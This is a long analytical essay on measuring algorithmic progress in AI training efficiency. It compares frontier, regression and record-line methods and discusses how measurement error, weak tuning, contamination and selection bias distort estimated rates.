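Cazals, Florens and Simar proposed the order-m frontier in 2002 to make envelopes less sensitive to outliers. To calculate it, one draws m models at random from all those that reached a given score, notes the lowest log compute among them, and averages this minimum over many draws. With m = 1 the frontier is the plain average log compute, and as m increases it approaches the free disposal hull.

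In a sample of 50 models, the one with the lowest compute appears in about 18% of draws of ten with replacement. If its compute is recorded as a thousandth of its true value, the free disposal hull falls by three orders of magnitude, while the order-10 frontier falls by about 0.55 orders of magnitude.

The order-m frontier also makes it easier to compare periods with different numbers of models, because the expected minimum of ten randomly drawn models hardly depends on how many there were to draw from.

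Applied separately to each year of the eight-model example, the order-m frontier moves from the whole-sample rate to the record rate as m increases:

| m | Chance that a draw contains only ordinary models | Fall in compute (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.50 |

Like the choice of percentile, the choice of m affects the rate only if the size or shape of the scatter changes over time.

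A related method, order-α, takes a percentile of compute among all models that scored at least as high, whereas quantile regression compares models with the same score. Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, found in simulations that order-α can fail to divide the data in the intended proportions. The failures were worst at percentiles far from the frontier, which matter least for measuring best practice. Most studies with partial frontiers also assume there is no noise, which is a more important limitation. Both methods limit the effect of a bad record, but neither estimates how much of the remaining scatter is error.

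### Forecasting fighter jets from an envelope

The record of envelopes in technology forecasting can be compared with that of regression. In *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) used the 19 American fighter jets that first flew before 1960 to predict when seven later ones would first fly. They measured each jet by its top speed, flying hours between failures, payload and missile range.

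The calculation starts in 1944, with the F-80 alone forming the frontier. If the next jet, two years later, extended the frontier by some factor, the yearly rate was the square root of that factor. A jet that did not extend the frontier had no effect on the rate. Inman and colleagues repeated this through 1959 and averaged the rates. To date a later jet, they measured how far its specifications exceeded the 1959 frontier and calculated how long the frontier would take to advance that far at that average rate.

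The F-15's specifications were 3.3 times the frontier, measured against jets with an average date of 1956. The forecasts imply improvement of about 7% a year, and at that rate a 3.3-fold improvement takes 18 years. The F-15 should therefore have flown around 1974, and it actually flew in 1972.

| Jet | Actual first flight | Envelope forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964 | 1959 |
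| F-14 | 1971 | 1977 | 1963 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978 | 1976 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974 | 1968 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1972 | 1968 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976 | 1972 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1978 | 1975 |

The envelope forecasts missed by 3.7 years on average and the regression forecasts by 6.4. This is encouraging for methods that use only the best models, but the sample is just seven jets. The paper's p-values are also inconsistent, at 7% and 13.7% in the text but 0.85% and 1.3% in the table. The envelope method assumes that performance improves by a constant percentage, whereas the regression fits a straight line between year and performance. Some of the envelope method's advantage may come from that assumption rather than from its choice of jets.

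The F-5E flew several years earlier than either method predicted because its designers had sacrificed range, which was not one of the four measures. An AI model trained heavily for one benchmark can appear unusually efficient for the same reason. Another problem affects only the envelope method. According to *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (2018), the step that measures how far a product exceeds the frontier sometimes has no solution.

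### Separating waste from noise in small samples

No published study appears to estimate a stochastic frontier for AI training compute. The nearest applications use data envelopment analysis and don't estimate a rate of progress. Zhou and colleagues compared 14 language models, treating resources such as training time and parameters as possible inputs and test results as outputs. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) compared models by the energy and water they use and the carbon they emit when answering queries, with a composite benchmark score as the output.

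Separating waste from noise in training compute would need a large sample. Because noise is symmetric, the only sign of waste in a single set of models is a longer tail on the wasteful side. This is usually measured by the third moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean. If waste is half-normal with scale σ_u, the third moment equals 0.218 σ_u³. Suppose the scatter in log compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 and σ_u is 0.45, so the average model uses 2.3 times the frontier compute. The third moment is then about 0.020. With 231 models, as in the regression by Ho and colleagues, its sampling error is also about 0.020, so in roughly one sample in six the longer tail would be on the efficient side by chance.

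Simar and Wilson found the same problem in simulations. When σ_u equalled σ_v, the tail was on the wrong side in almost a third of samples of 100 and in 3.5% of samples of 1,000. When σ_u² was a tenth of σ_v², it was on the wrong side in about 20% of samples of 100,000. When the tail is on the wrong side, maximum likelihood estimates inefficiency as exactly zero and gives the same slopes as least squares, even though the simulated data contain inefficiency.

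Researchers who estimate zero inefficiency typically look for new data or change the model. Simar and Wilson argue that they should collect a larger sample. Simar and Wilson also knew of no published paper that reported an estimate of zero. If such estimates are rarely published, published studies as a group will overstate inefficiency.

In the original study, Aigner and colleagues ran simulations with a constant term and found it hard to estimate the balance between inefficiency and noise, even with 100 observations. They then applied the model to the metal industry in 28 American states and to farming in 48. Inefficiency made up less than 1% of the variance in both, and the slopes were almost the same as with least squares. These results may be a poor guide to individual firms, because the data were state averages. If every state has a similar mix of efficient and inefficient firms, average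 inefficiency will be similar in every state and add little to the variance.

The assumed shape of the distribution of waste can also mislead in large samples. A half-normal distribution implies that the most common amount of waste is close to none. If most developers waste a similar, moderate amount, their scatter is nearly symmetric and the estimation will count it as noise. That puts the frontier too high but doesn't bias the estimated rate as long as the pattern stays the same. If errors in the compute figures become more lopsided over time, an analyst who assumes symmetric noise will mistake this for a change in waste.

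*Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) assumes that some producers operate arbitrarily close to the frontier, whatever their inputs, instead of assuming a shape for inefficiency. For AI, this would mean that some developers come close to the minimum compute needed at every date and score. That is plausible for a score that many developers have reached, but much less so for the highest scores, which may have been reached by only one or two models that perhaps used more compute than necessary.

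Repeated observations of the same developers offer another way to avoid assuming a shape. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model from 1984 in which each firm has its own constant level of inefficiency. In AI terms, the equation is

log C = a_i + bP − rt + v

where a_i is a separate constant for developer i. The constants absorb the differences in waste between developers, and r comes from how each developer's compute changes over time. This would help if the mix of efficient and wasteful developers in the data had changed. It doesn't help in the eight-model example, where the ordinary developer's own waste is growing, and the estimate is again 0.3.

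Later versions let each firm's inefficiency follow its own path over time. In the example, that gives a fall of 0.5 a year for the efficient developer and 0.1 for the ordinary one. The efficient developer's rate matches the frontier rate only if its inefficiency is constant. If its inefficiency grew by 0.1 a year, the true frontier would be falling by 0.6 a year, and the eight compute figures would be the same.

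## Whether the scatter is poor training or measurement error

Samples of AI models are so small that the shape of the scatter rarely shows how much of it comes from poor training. The alternative is to look at what caused the scatter. Suppose two models have the same score but one used ten times as much compute. If its developer trained it badly, the lower compute figure shows what was possible, and including the higher one only makes the estimate less accurate. But if the lower figure was a wrong guess, the record is an error, and an average over many models is closer to the truth.

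### Weak tuning

The clearest evidence of inefficient training comes from older academic work, because researchers repeated it under controlled conditions. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained LSTMs and two newer designs, using an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate. On Penn Treebank, one of the benchmarks in the 2024 regression, their best LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3, compared with 78.4 for a published LSTM of that size from 2014. Repeating a run with a different random start changed the result by only about 0.4, which is too little to explain the gap.

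Part of the gap comes from two techniques that the 2014 model lacked. An LSTM from 2016 with 28 million parameters already used both and scored 69.0. The difference between 69.0 and 58.3 is therefore a better measure of tuning, though it also includes the effect of some small changes to the architecture. If loss falls as the twentieth root of compute, as Ho and colleagues estimated, going from 69.0 to 58.3 by scale alone would take about 2.3 times the compute, and going from 78.4 to 58.3 would take about 4 times.

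Reusing settings from another dataset also made results worse. On WikiText-2, an LSTM scored 76.3 with settings chosen for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2, a difference equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had obtained their WikiText-2 results with reused settings.

With equal tuning, the LSTM came first on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, although both newer designs had beaten it in the published results. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a well-tuned plain LSTM beat the best published results on both datasets. So some of the apparent progress in architecture before 2017 came from differences in how carefully researchers had tuned their models.

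However, compute figures normally cover only the final run and leave out tuning, which took about 1,500 trial runs for one LSTM. A developer who tunes thoroughly can therefore look twice as efficient as one who doesn't, despite using far more compute in total.

### Repeated data, unbalanced models and other aims

Many academic models were also trained on the same small dataset many times over. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) describes two-layer models that went through Penn Treebank about 400 times. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the benefit of repeating text drops considerably after about four passes. Training for 400 passes takes 100 times as much compute as training for four. In one experiment by Melis and colleagues, on predicting text character by character, 14 passes were enough to match an earlier model that had needed roughly ten times as many.

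The same runs can also cause measurement error. In their main regression, Ho and colleagues counted each training text once, however often the model passed through it. For a model trained for 400 passes, multiplying parameters by dataset size therefore gives a compute estimate 400 times too low, which could make an extremely inefficient model look like a record-setting one.

Developers can also waste compute by making a model too large for its training text. Ho and colleagues compared the scaling law that most developers followed before 2022 with the one that replaced it. Following the newer law reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. But PaLM was close to the best practice of its date, so the switch to the newer law counts as algorithmic progress, and only developers who kept to the old law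 after 2022 were inefficient.

Other developers use extra training compute deliberately. A small model trained on far more text than its size calls for takes less compute to run than a larger model with the same score. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model about tenfold. A company with many users may choose this, and its model isn't badly trained even though it used more training compute than its score required. Averaging over more models doesn't remove this excess, because the compute figures are correct. A line through the record-setting models leaves it out, which is right if the question is how little training compute a score requires.

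Academic models may look poorly trained partly because they are small. If better algorithms help large runs more than small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a small run can be as good as its size allows and still look inefficient compared with a curve based on equal gains at every scale.

### Differences between and within developers

For recent models, the most direct estimates come from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, and fitted

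log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log C + period effect + developer effect + residual

where log C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. An effect of e in log-odds improves the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79) would, so each effect translates into a difference in efficiency.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, developers 14% and the release period about 7%. The other 47% is unexplained. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI's is about 10 times, but its standard error is consistent with anything from 0.2 to more than 500 times.

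Models from the same developer also differ greatly. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On hard mathematics problems, the ratio is 186. By comparison, the regression estimate of shared progress from the first period to the last is a factor of 7.5. Fixed differences in skill between developers would therefore leave most of the scatter unexplained.

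Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation, fine-tuning and the general uncertainty of training as likely causes of the scatter. All of these are real differences between models. But the residual also contains every error in the compute figures and scores, and the regression can't separate those errors from the real differences.

The data partly answers this question. It covers 770 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, most of them fine-tuned versions, and uses training-text figures found for 211 base models. When several models share a base, differences in their scores can come from better fine-tuning or from training on the test questions, but not from an error in the base's compute.

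### Errors in compute figures

Some of the differences between developers probably come from errors in the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for a later version of the same model, which MIRI used, is 3.8 × 10^24, about a seventeenth of that. Multiplying all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and by six gives almost exactly 10^25.8, but only 37 billion of those parameters are active. The figure is therefore about 18 times too high, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek seems hardly more efficient than a small developer.

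This also affects how much compute appears to have grown. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, with 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 10^27.6, an increase of about 5,000 times. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from a website that estimates undisclosed model sizes. Without those estimates, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3, and the increase is about 80 times. Counting only DeepSeek-V3's active parameters reduces the increase to 4 times.

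The lowest compute figures are even more suspect. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. The later model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. Nvidia made the Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, so the figure probably omits the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues similarly left known distilled models out of their main benchmark-based calculation because the compute of the final run may not reflect the total needed to produce the capability.

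When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. From the same starting point, that implies a model trained with about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. With that much compute, a model with 1 billion parameters could have been trained on only 2.6 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what developers commonly use. A training run that efficient is hard to believe. The token count may cover only the data used to fine-tune a model that someone else had already trained.

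Outsiders also have to estimate training compute from incomplete information when developers disclose little. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that an analyst may have to infer the type of chip from the company and the year, and guess the number format from the date. The analyst then assumes what share of the chips' peak speed the training run achieved, typically 30% to 50%. That range alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.7, and a wrong number format can add a larger error because chips run much faster at low precision. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists training compute, fine-tuning compute and the base model in separate fields, so the compute figure for a model built on another can easily be incomplete.

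A few such errors can greatly change the slope of a record line. An early version of MIRI's estimate was about 200 times a year because a couple of models, including Alibaba's Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, had wrong compute figures in Epoch AI's database. Correcting the figures lowered the estimate to 57 times a year, so the errors had added more than half an order of magnitude a year. By contrast, a least-squares fit of log compute against date, using 89 models over two and a half years, would steepen by only about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year if the figures for the last two models were 30 times too low.

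The author looked for errors among the models that most affected the trend. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it mainly finds figures that are too low. If an efficient model's figure is too high, the model may never set a record, so nobody has a reason to check the figure.

### Errors in performance

A score can mislead as much as a compute figure. The table converts some differences in testing and training data into the change in compute that would have the same effect. The perplexity rows use the twentieth-root rule, and those with percentages assume a starting perplexity of 20. The MMLU-Pro row uses the coefficient of 0.79 from the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

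| Source of the difference | Effect on measured performance | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up the test text, or testing on overlapping passages | About 10% lower perplexity | 2 |
| Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words | About 30% lower perplexity | 13 |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles falls from 8.27 to 5.59 | 60 |
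| A more favourable prompt, or some leaked questions | MMLU-Pro score rises from 30% to 35% | 1.9 |

The factors are large because performance improves so slowly with compute, and they would be smaller if the true exponent were higher.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists inconsistent test set-ups among the limitations of measuring compute efficiency. Mertens and colleagues had to accept some inconsistency because they took 87 models from a leaderboard where developers reported some of the scores themselves. For the mathematics benchmark, they also combined results from tests with four worked examples and tests with none. Sampling error matters much less, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. At a score of 30%, it is equivalent to a difference of only about 6% in compute.

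Some measurement errors also change steadily over time. Language models predict text better when they can read more of the preceding text, and the amount they can read has grown. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that these longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They regard longer contexts as partly a form of progress, but the estimate shows how a gradual change in testing could appear in a regression as an improvement in training.

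Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, can only raise a score, so a contaminated model looks more efficient than it is. This violates the stochastic frontier model's assumption that noise is symmetric. The error is worst for a trend estimated from record-setting models, because contaminated models are more likely to set records.

### How much of the scatter could be error

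If the size of the measurement errors is known from another source, an analyst can subtract their variance from the total and treat the remainder as real differences in efficiency. This avoids having to detect a longer tail in a small sample.

For models from the same developer, the 41-fold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 orders of magnitude, if the scatter is normal. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence grades in its database now refer to 90% intervals. An interval from a third of the estimate to three times it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29. Compute errors of that size would account for about a fifth of the variance, so most of the scatter would be real. If the intervals were a factor of 10 in each direction, the standard deviation would be 0.61, and compute errors could account for more than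 90% of the variance.

Whether the scatter is real therefore depends on which models are in the sample. Most of it is probably real for models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, because a factor of 41 is far larger than the usual errors in those figures. For closed models, the scatter could be mostly measurement error. Errors in measured performance also need to be considered, and Epoch AI has moved its capabilities index to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

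### The bias of a minimum

Suppose that methods never improve, all developers are equally efficient, and the errors in log compute are normal with a standard deviation of σ. The average figure is then correct, but the lowest of n figures is too low by σ × m_n on average, where

m_n = n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is 1.54 for 10 models and 2.51 for 100. With σ = 0.3, growth from 10 to 100 models therefore lowers the record by 0.3 × (2.51 − 1.54), which is 0.29 orders of magnitude or a factor of 1.95, although nothing has improved.

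How much this adds to the yearly rate depends on the size of the noise and on how long the growth from 10 to 100 models takes:

| Noise (orders of magnitude) | False improvement in total | Per year, if it takes 1 year | Per year, if it takes 2 years | Per year, if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 1.12 times | 1.05 times |
| 0.3 | 1.95 times | 1.95 times | 1.40 times | 1.14 times |
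| 0.6 | 3.8 times | 3.8 times | 1.95 times | 1.31 times |

Measurement error doesn't bias the slope if methods improve steadily and the number of new models is constant. Suppose the compute needed falls by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, ten models come out every year, and the noise is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The lowest figure in each year is then 0.46 too low on average. Because this average error is the same every year, a line through the yearly minimums still falls by 0.5 a year.

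The running minimum behaves similarly. It also includes all the older models, but progress soon makes them irrelevant, because a two-year-old model would need an error an order of magnitude lower than a new model's to keep the record. The record therefore settles at a roughly constant distance below the true line, about 0.4 with 30 new models a year.

Measurement error inflates the estimated rate more in a short series of records than in a long one. The series starts with a single model, whose error is zero on average, and drops towards its usual distance below the true trend as competitors appear. If this extra fall of 0.4 orders of magnitude happens within a one-year series, a true rate of 0.5 a year appears as 0.9, or 8 times a year instead of 3.2. Over ten years, the same fall adds only 0.04 a year, and the estimate is about 3.5 times a year.

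For MIRI's most trustworthy threshold, with 51 models and 28 months of records, the calculation gives an approximate upper limit on the effect of noise. With errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude and no progress, the lowest of the 51 figures would be 0.68 too low, which would look like a fall of about 0.3 a year. The estimated slope was 0.93, so noise of that size would leave a fall of at least 0.6 a year, or about 4 times, provided that the compute figure for GPT-4, the first record, is right. With errors of 0.6, noise could explain nearly two-thirds of the slope.

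A growing number of models keeps pushing the record down, even in a long series. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. These forecasts count models by compute, not score, but they give a rough idea of how fast the number of competing models could grow. If that number grew from 30 to 200 over three years, noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude would add about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year to the measured trend.

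The same arithmetic applies when the scatter comes from real differences in efficiency. As more developers try, the best result is likely to improve even if nobody discovers a new method. But here the fall in record compute is real, because somebody did train a model with that little. It matters to a regulator as much as a fall caused by a new algorithm, but it is less useful to a forecaster because it would slow if the number of developers stopped growing.

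### How weak runs and noise affect the whole-sample slope

A fit to all models is much less sensitive to the number of models, but it depends on the share that are poorly trained. Suppose a share w of the models use δ orders of magnitude more compute than good practice requires, and the rest use no excess. The average excess is w × δ. If the share rises by Δw a year, the fitted line falls too slowly by δ × Δw orders of magnitude a year.

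If weak runs use ten times the necessary compute, δ = 1. When their share rises from 20% to 50% in three years, average waste grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and a true rate of 3.2 times a year appears as 2.5. If the share falls from 50% to 20%, the estimate is 4.0. A rise of 10 percentage points a year in the share of weak runs lowers the whole-sample slope by about as much as a yearly doubling of the number of models raises the slope of the record line when noise is 0.3.

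Noise is a reason to use many models, but a larger sample doesn't always remove its effect. The usual regression predicts performance from recorded compute and date. Errors in recorded compute make it look less useful than it is, so the regression credits too much of the improvement to the date. Let V be the variance of the errors, W the variance of true log compute among models of the same date, and h the yearly growth of log compute in the sample. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the estimated rate tends towards

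r + (r + h) × V/W

where r is the true rate in orders of magnitude a year. With r = 0.3, h = 0.5, errors of 0.3 and a true spread of 0.9, the estimate is 0.39, or 2.4 times a year instead of 2. With errors of 0.6, it is 0.66, or 4.5 times. Both the whole-sample fit and the record line can therefore overstate progress because of errors in compute.

The problem was probably smaller in the 2024 regression, because academic papers usually state parameter counts and dataset sizes. It is more serious for recent closed models. An analyst can avoid it by predicting log compute from performance and date, but errors in the scores then bias the estimate in the other direction, making progress look too slow if scores are rising. When the errors and the amount of waste are unrelated to the date, the true rate should lie between the two estimates. A wide gap between them would show that the scatter, whatever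 its cause, is too large for either to be reliable.

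## Whether the mix of models in the sample distorts the rate

A trend fitted to all published models could have the wrong slope even if every compute figure and score were accurate, because developers choose how much compute to use, and those with good methods may choose differently from those with poor ones. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this biases the 2024 regression on language-model losses.

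### When better methods go with more or less compute

The 2024 regression treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Whitfill instead gives each model its own algorithmic quality, which the analyst can't observe. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that only the amount of training data limits performance and that the irreducible loss is zero. Let x be the natural logarithm of the number of training tokens, t the date in years, r the true yearly rate of progress, and e the model's quality compared with the average for its date. Then

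ln L = constant − β (x + rt + e)

The analyst, who can't see e, fits

ln L = constant − β̂ (x + r̂t)

Suppose one more unit of x goes with k more units of e, on average, among models of the same date. The loss then falls by β from the extra data and by βk from the better methods, so the fitted exponent is β̂ = β(1 + k).

Over time, suppose that x grows by h a year. Average quality relative to the date is always zero, so the loss falls by β(h + r) a year. The fitted equation has to reproduce this fall, which means that β̂(h + r̂) = β(h + r). Combining the two results gives

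r̂ = (h + r)/(1 + k) − h

The estimated rate is too low if developers with better methods also use more data (k > 0), and too high if they use less (k < 0). This result requires k to be greater than −1, since otherwise more data would seem to make models worse. The same argument applies to parameters and compute.

Whitfill gives plausible reasons why k could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make k positive. But if Anthropic, say, had better methods than xAI, it might already lead with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more, which would make k negative.

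The evidence on the direction of the distortion is also mixed. A commenter on Byrnes's (2026) essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three families of models. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, reached the same scores on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute that the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models needed in 2023. DeepMind had a larger budget, and its models were more efficient, possibly because its training data was much better. Mertens and colleagues likewise estimate that every major developer is more efficient than small developers. Among the major developers, those with larger models seem less efficient, but that relationship is not statistically significant. A sample that mixes universities with large companies may therefore understate progress, while one limited to leading companies may overstate it.

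### How large the bias could be

Whitfill tested the result by simulation, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set r at 0.45, which he describes as 45% a year (e^0.45 is a yearly factor of about 1.6). He gave each model a random quality, varied how strongly quality correlated with dataset size, and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. By the formula for r̂, these results imply that h is about 0.95 and that k is about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other. The first and last rows of the table extend the same calculation to perfect correlation.

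| Correlation of quality with dataset size | Estimated r | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.45 (the true rate) | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 1.2 |
| 1 | about 0 | 1.0 |

At the extremes, the regression's estimate of progress is either about four times too high or zero. The size of the error depends on how much quality varies between developers, a figure Whitfill chose himself, and he warns against taking the exact results too seriously.

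Whitfill also suggested that the 2024 estimate might be about nine times too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on data of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 regression gave 0.04. Because the rate is the date coefficient divided by the exponent, an exponent nine times as large would cut the rate to a ninth. Progress of 2.6 times a year would become 1.1 times a year. He calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

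His own equations show that selection can't explain the whole gap. In the 2024 preprint, the exponent on data was 0.040 and the date coefficient was 0.036. With datasets growing at a rate of h = 0.95, log loss fell by about 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.036 = 0.074 a year. If the true exponent were 0.37, dataset growth alone would have lowered log loss by 0.35 a year, almost five times the actual fall, and training methods would have had to get much worse every year to offset the difference. The ninefold correction is wrong because it changes the exponent but keeps the old date coefficient, although selection would have biased both.

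A more likely explanation is that the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove. The preferred version of the 2024 regression sets the irreducible loss to zero, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms.

The replies have mostly accepted the criticism without testing the number. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but his best guess for current progress was still 10 times a year. An early version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* said the note found that progress may be an order of magnitude smaller, a stronger claim than Whitfill made. A later estimate by Whitfill and two co-authors, which Epoch AI lists at 3 times a year, is also well above 1.1.

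Mertens and colleagues give each developer its own constant, but this doesn't remove differences among a developer's models, and changes in who publishes can still affect the estimate. In their full sample, all of the 7.5-fold gain occurs between the first period and the second. Among the major developers alone, the estimated gain continues into the third period, although the figures are imprecise. One possible reason is that a growing share of weak models from small developers hid later progress in the full sample.

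### Selecting by record status

A record line avoids this bias because it doesn't use an exponent. But keeping a model because it used unusually little compute selects on the outcome under study, which can create another bias even when all the data are correct.

Suppose two developers' methods never improve. To reach a certain score, developer A needs 10^24 FLOP and developer B needs 10^25. If B gets there first and A follows six months later, the lowest compute on record falls tenfold in half a year, a rate of 100-fold a year. If A gets there first, B sets no record and the score gives no slope. Across many scores, the average slope is therefore 100-fold a year, even though neither developer improved. If the lines were instead fitted through both models at every score, and each developer came first half the time, they would rise as often as they fell and the average slope would be zero.

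Real record lines also contain genuine progress, so the bias is smaller than in this example. Its size depends on who tends to reach a new score first. If developers with weaker methods use more compute to make up for them, they will often be first, and the record will start at a high level of compute. This negative correlation between quality and compute inflates both the record-line and whole-sample estimates. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the first record is already efficient, and the record-line estimate is less biased than the whole-sample one.

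The direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues between models with nearly equal capabilities don't solve the problem, because they also included only record-setting models. Epoch AI puts the central estimate from these comparisons at an efficiency gain of about 10 times a year, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400 times.

### Closed models and missing early models

Models without a compute estimate are missing from all these calculations. Epoch AI considers the shortage of good data the main reason published rates are so uncertain.

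Leaving closed models out of the sample can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the most efficient closed models need half as much compute as the most efficient open ones in the first year, but only an eighth as much three years later. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.9 orders of magnitude, so a trend fitted to the record-setting open models underestimates progress by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If efficiency actually improves by a factor of 3.2 a year, the estimate from open models would be only 2.0.

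Rough estimates can fill some of these gaps, but they add noise. Mertens and colleagues used outside guesses for 16 models because excluding them would have removed several leading closed models from the sample. Their qualitative results held when they dropped those 16, which is reassuring about the role of scale but doesn't show that the remaining models are representative.

The decision to publish can also create a correlation between quality and compute. A small model from a university is more likely to appear in a paper if it is good for its size, whereas a very large model attracts attention whatever its quality. Published small models would then be better than small models in general. Among published models, quality would tend to be higher where compute is lower, k would be negative, and the regression would overstate progress.

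Missing early models are a more concrete problem for the record method, because they leave GPT-4 as the starting point at MIRI's four lowest thresholds. At the threshold of 5, the fitted line falls by about 2.9 orders of magnitude in 2.4 years, or a factor of 16 a year. If a hypothetical model from March 2021 had already scored 5 with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the fall to the last record would be about 1.9 orders of magnitude over 4.4 years, or a factor of only 2.7 a year. The problem is negligible at the threshold of 20, which GPT-4 only just passed.

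An older starting point gives a lower figure in one case that Epoch AI describes. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to convert this improvement into a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

If the benefit of an algorithm depends on how much compute a developer uses, there is no single true rate for a sample to estimate. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem in published data by training models themselves and changing only the algorithms.

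Researchers began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. A newer activation function (the operation that lets a network represent curved relationships) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions by a factor of 1.44. Newer learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The gains overlapped. In the revised version of the paper, the factors for four separate improvements multiply to 3.55, but making all four changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 1.33.

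They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same text. For each design, they fitted

L = 1.9 + A / C^a

to the lowest losses reached at each level of compute. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.067 for the LSTM. Let G be the factor by which an LSTM needs more compute than a modern transformer for the same loss. If the transformer uses C, setting the two losses equal gives

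G = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on C is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The old and new transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that most of the smaller improvements since 2017 help about equally at every scale.

The table shows the resulting gains over an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The yearly factors spread each gain evenly over the eleven years to 2023.

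| What the estimate covers | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tested algorithms, about 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 times | 1.2 |
| The same, plus published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models | 76 times | 1.5 |
| Extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the frontier of 2023 | 3,360 times | 2.1 |

The extrapolated gain is the product of a 352-fold gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from balancing parameters and data better, and a 2.6-fold gain from improvements that don't depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, or 88% together with the better balance.

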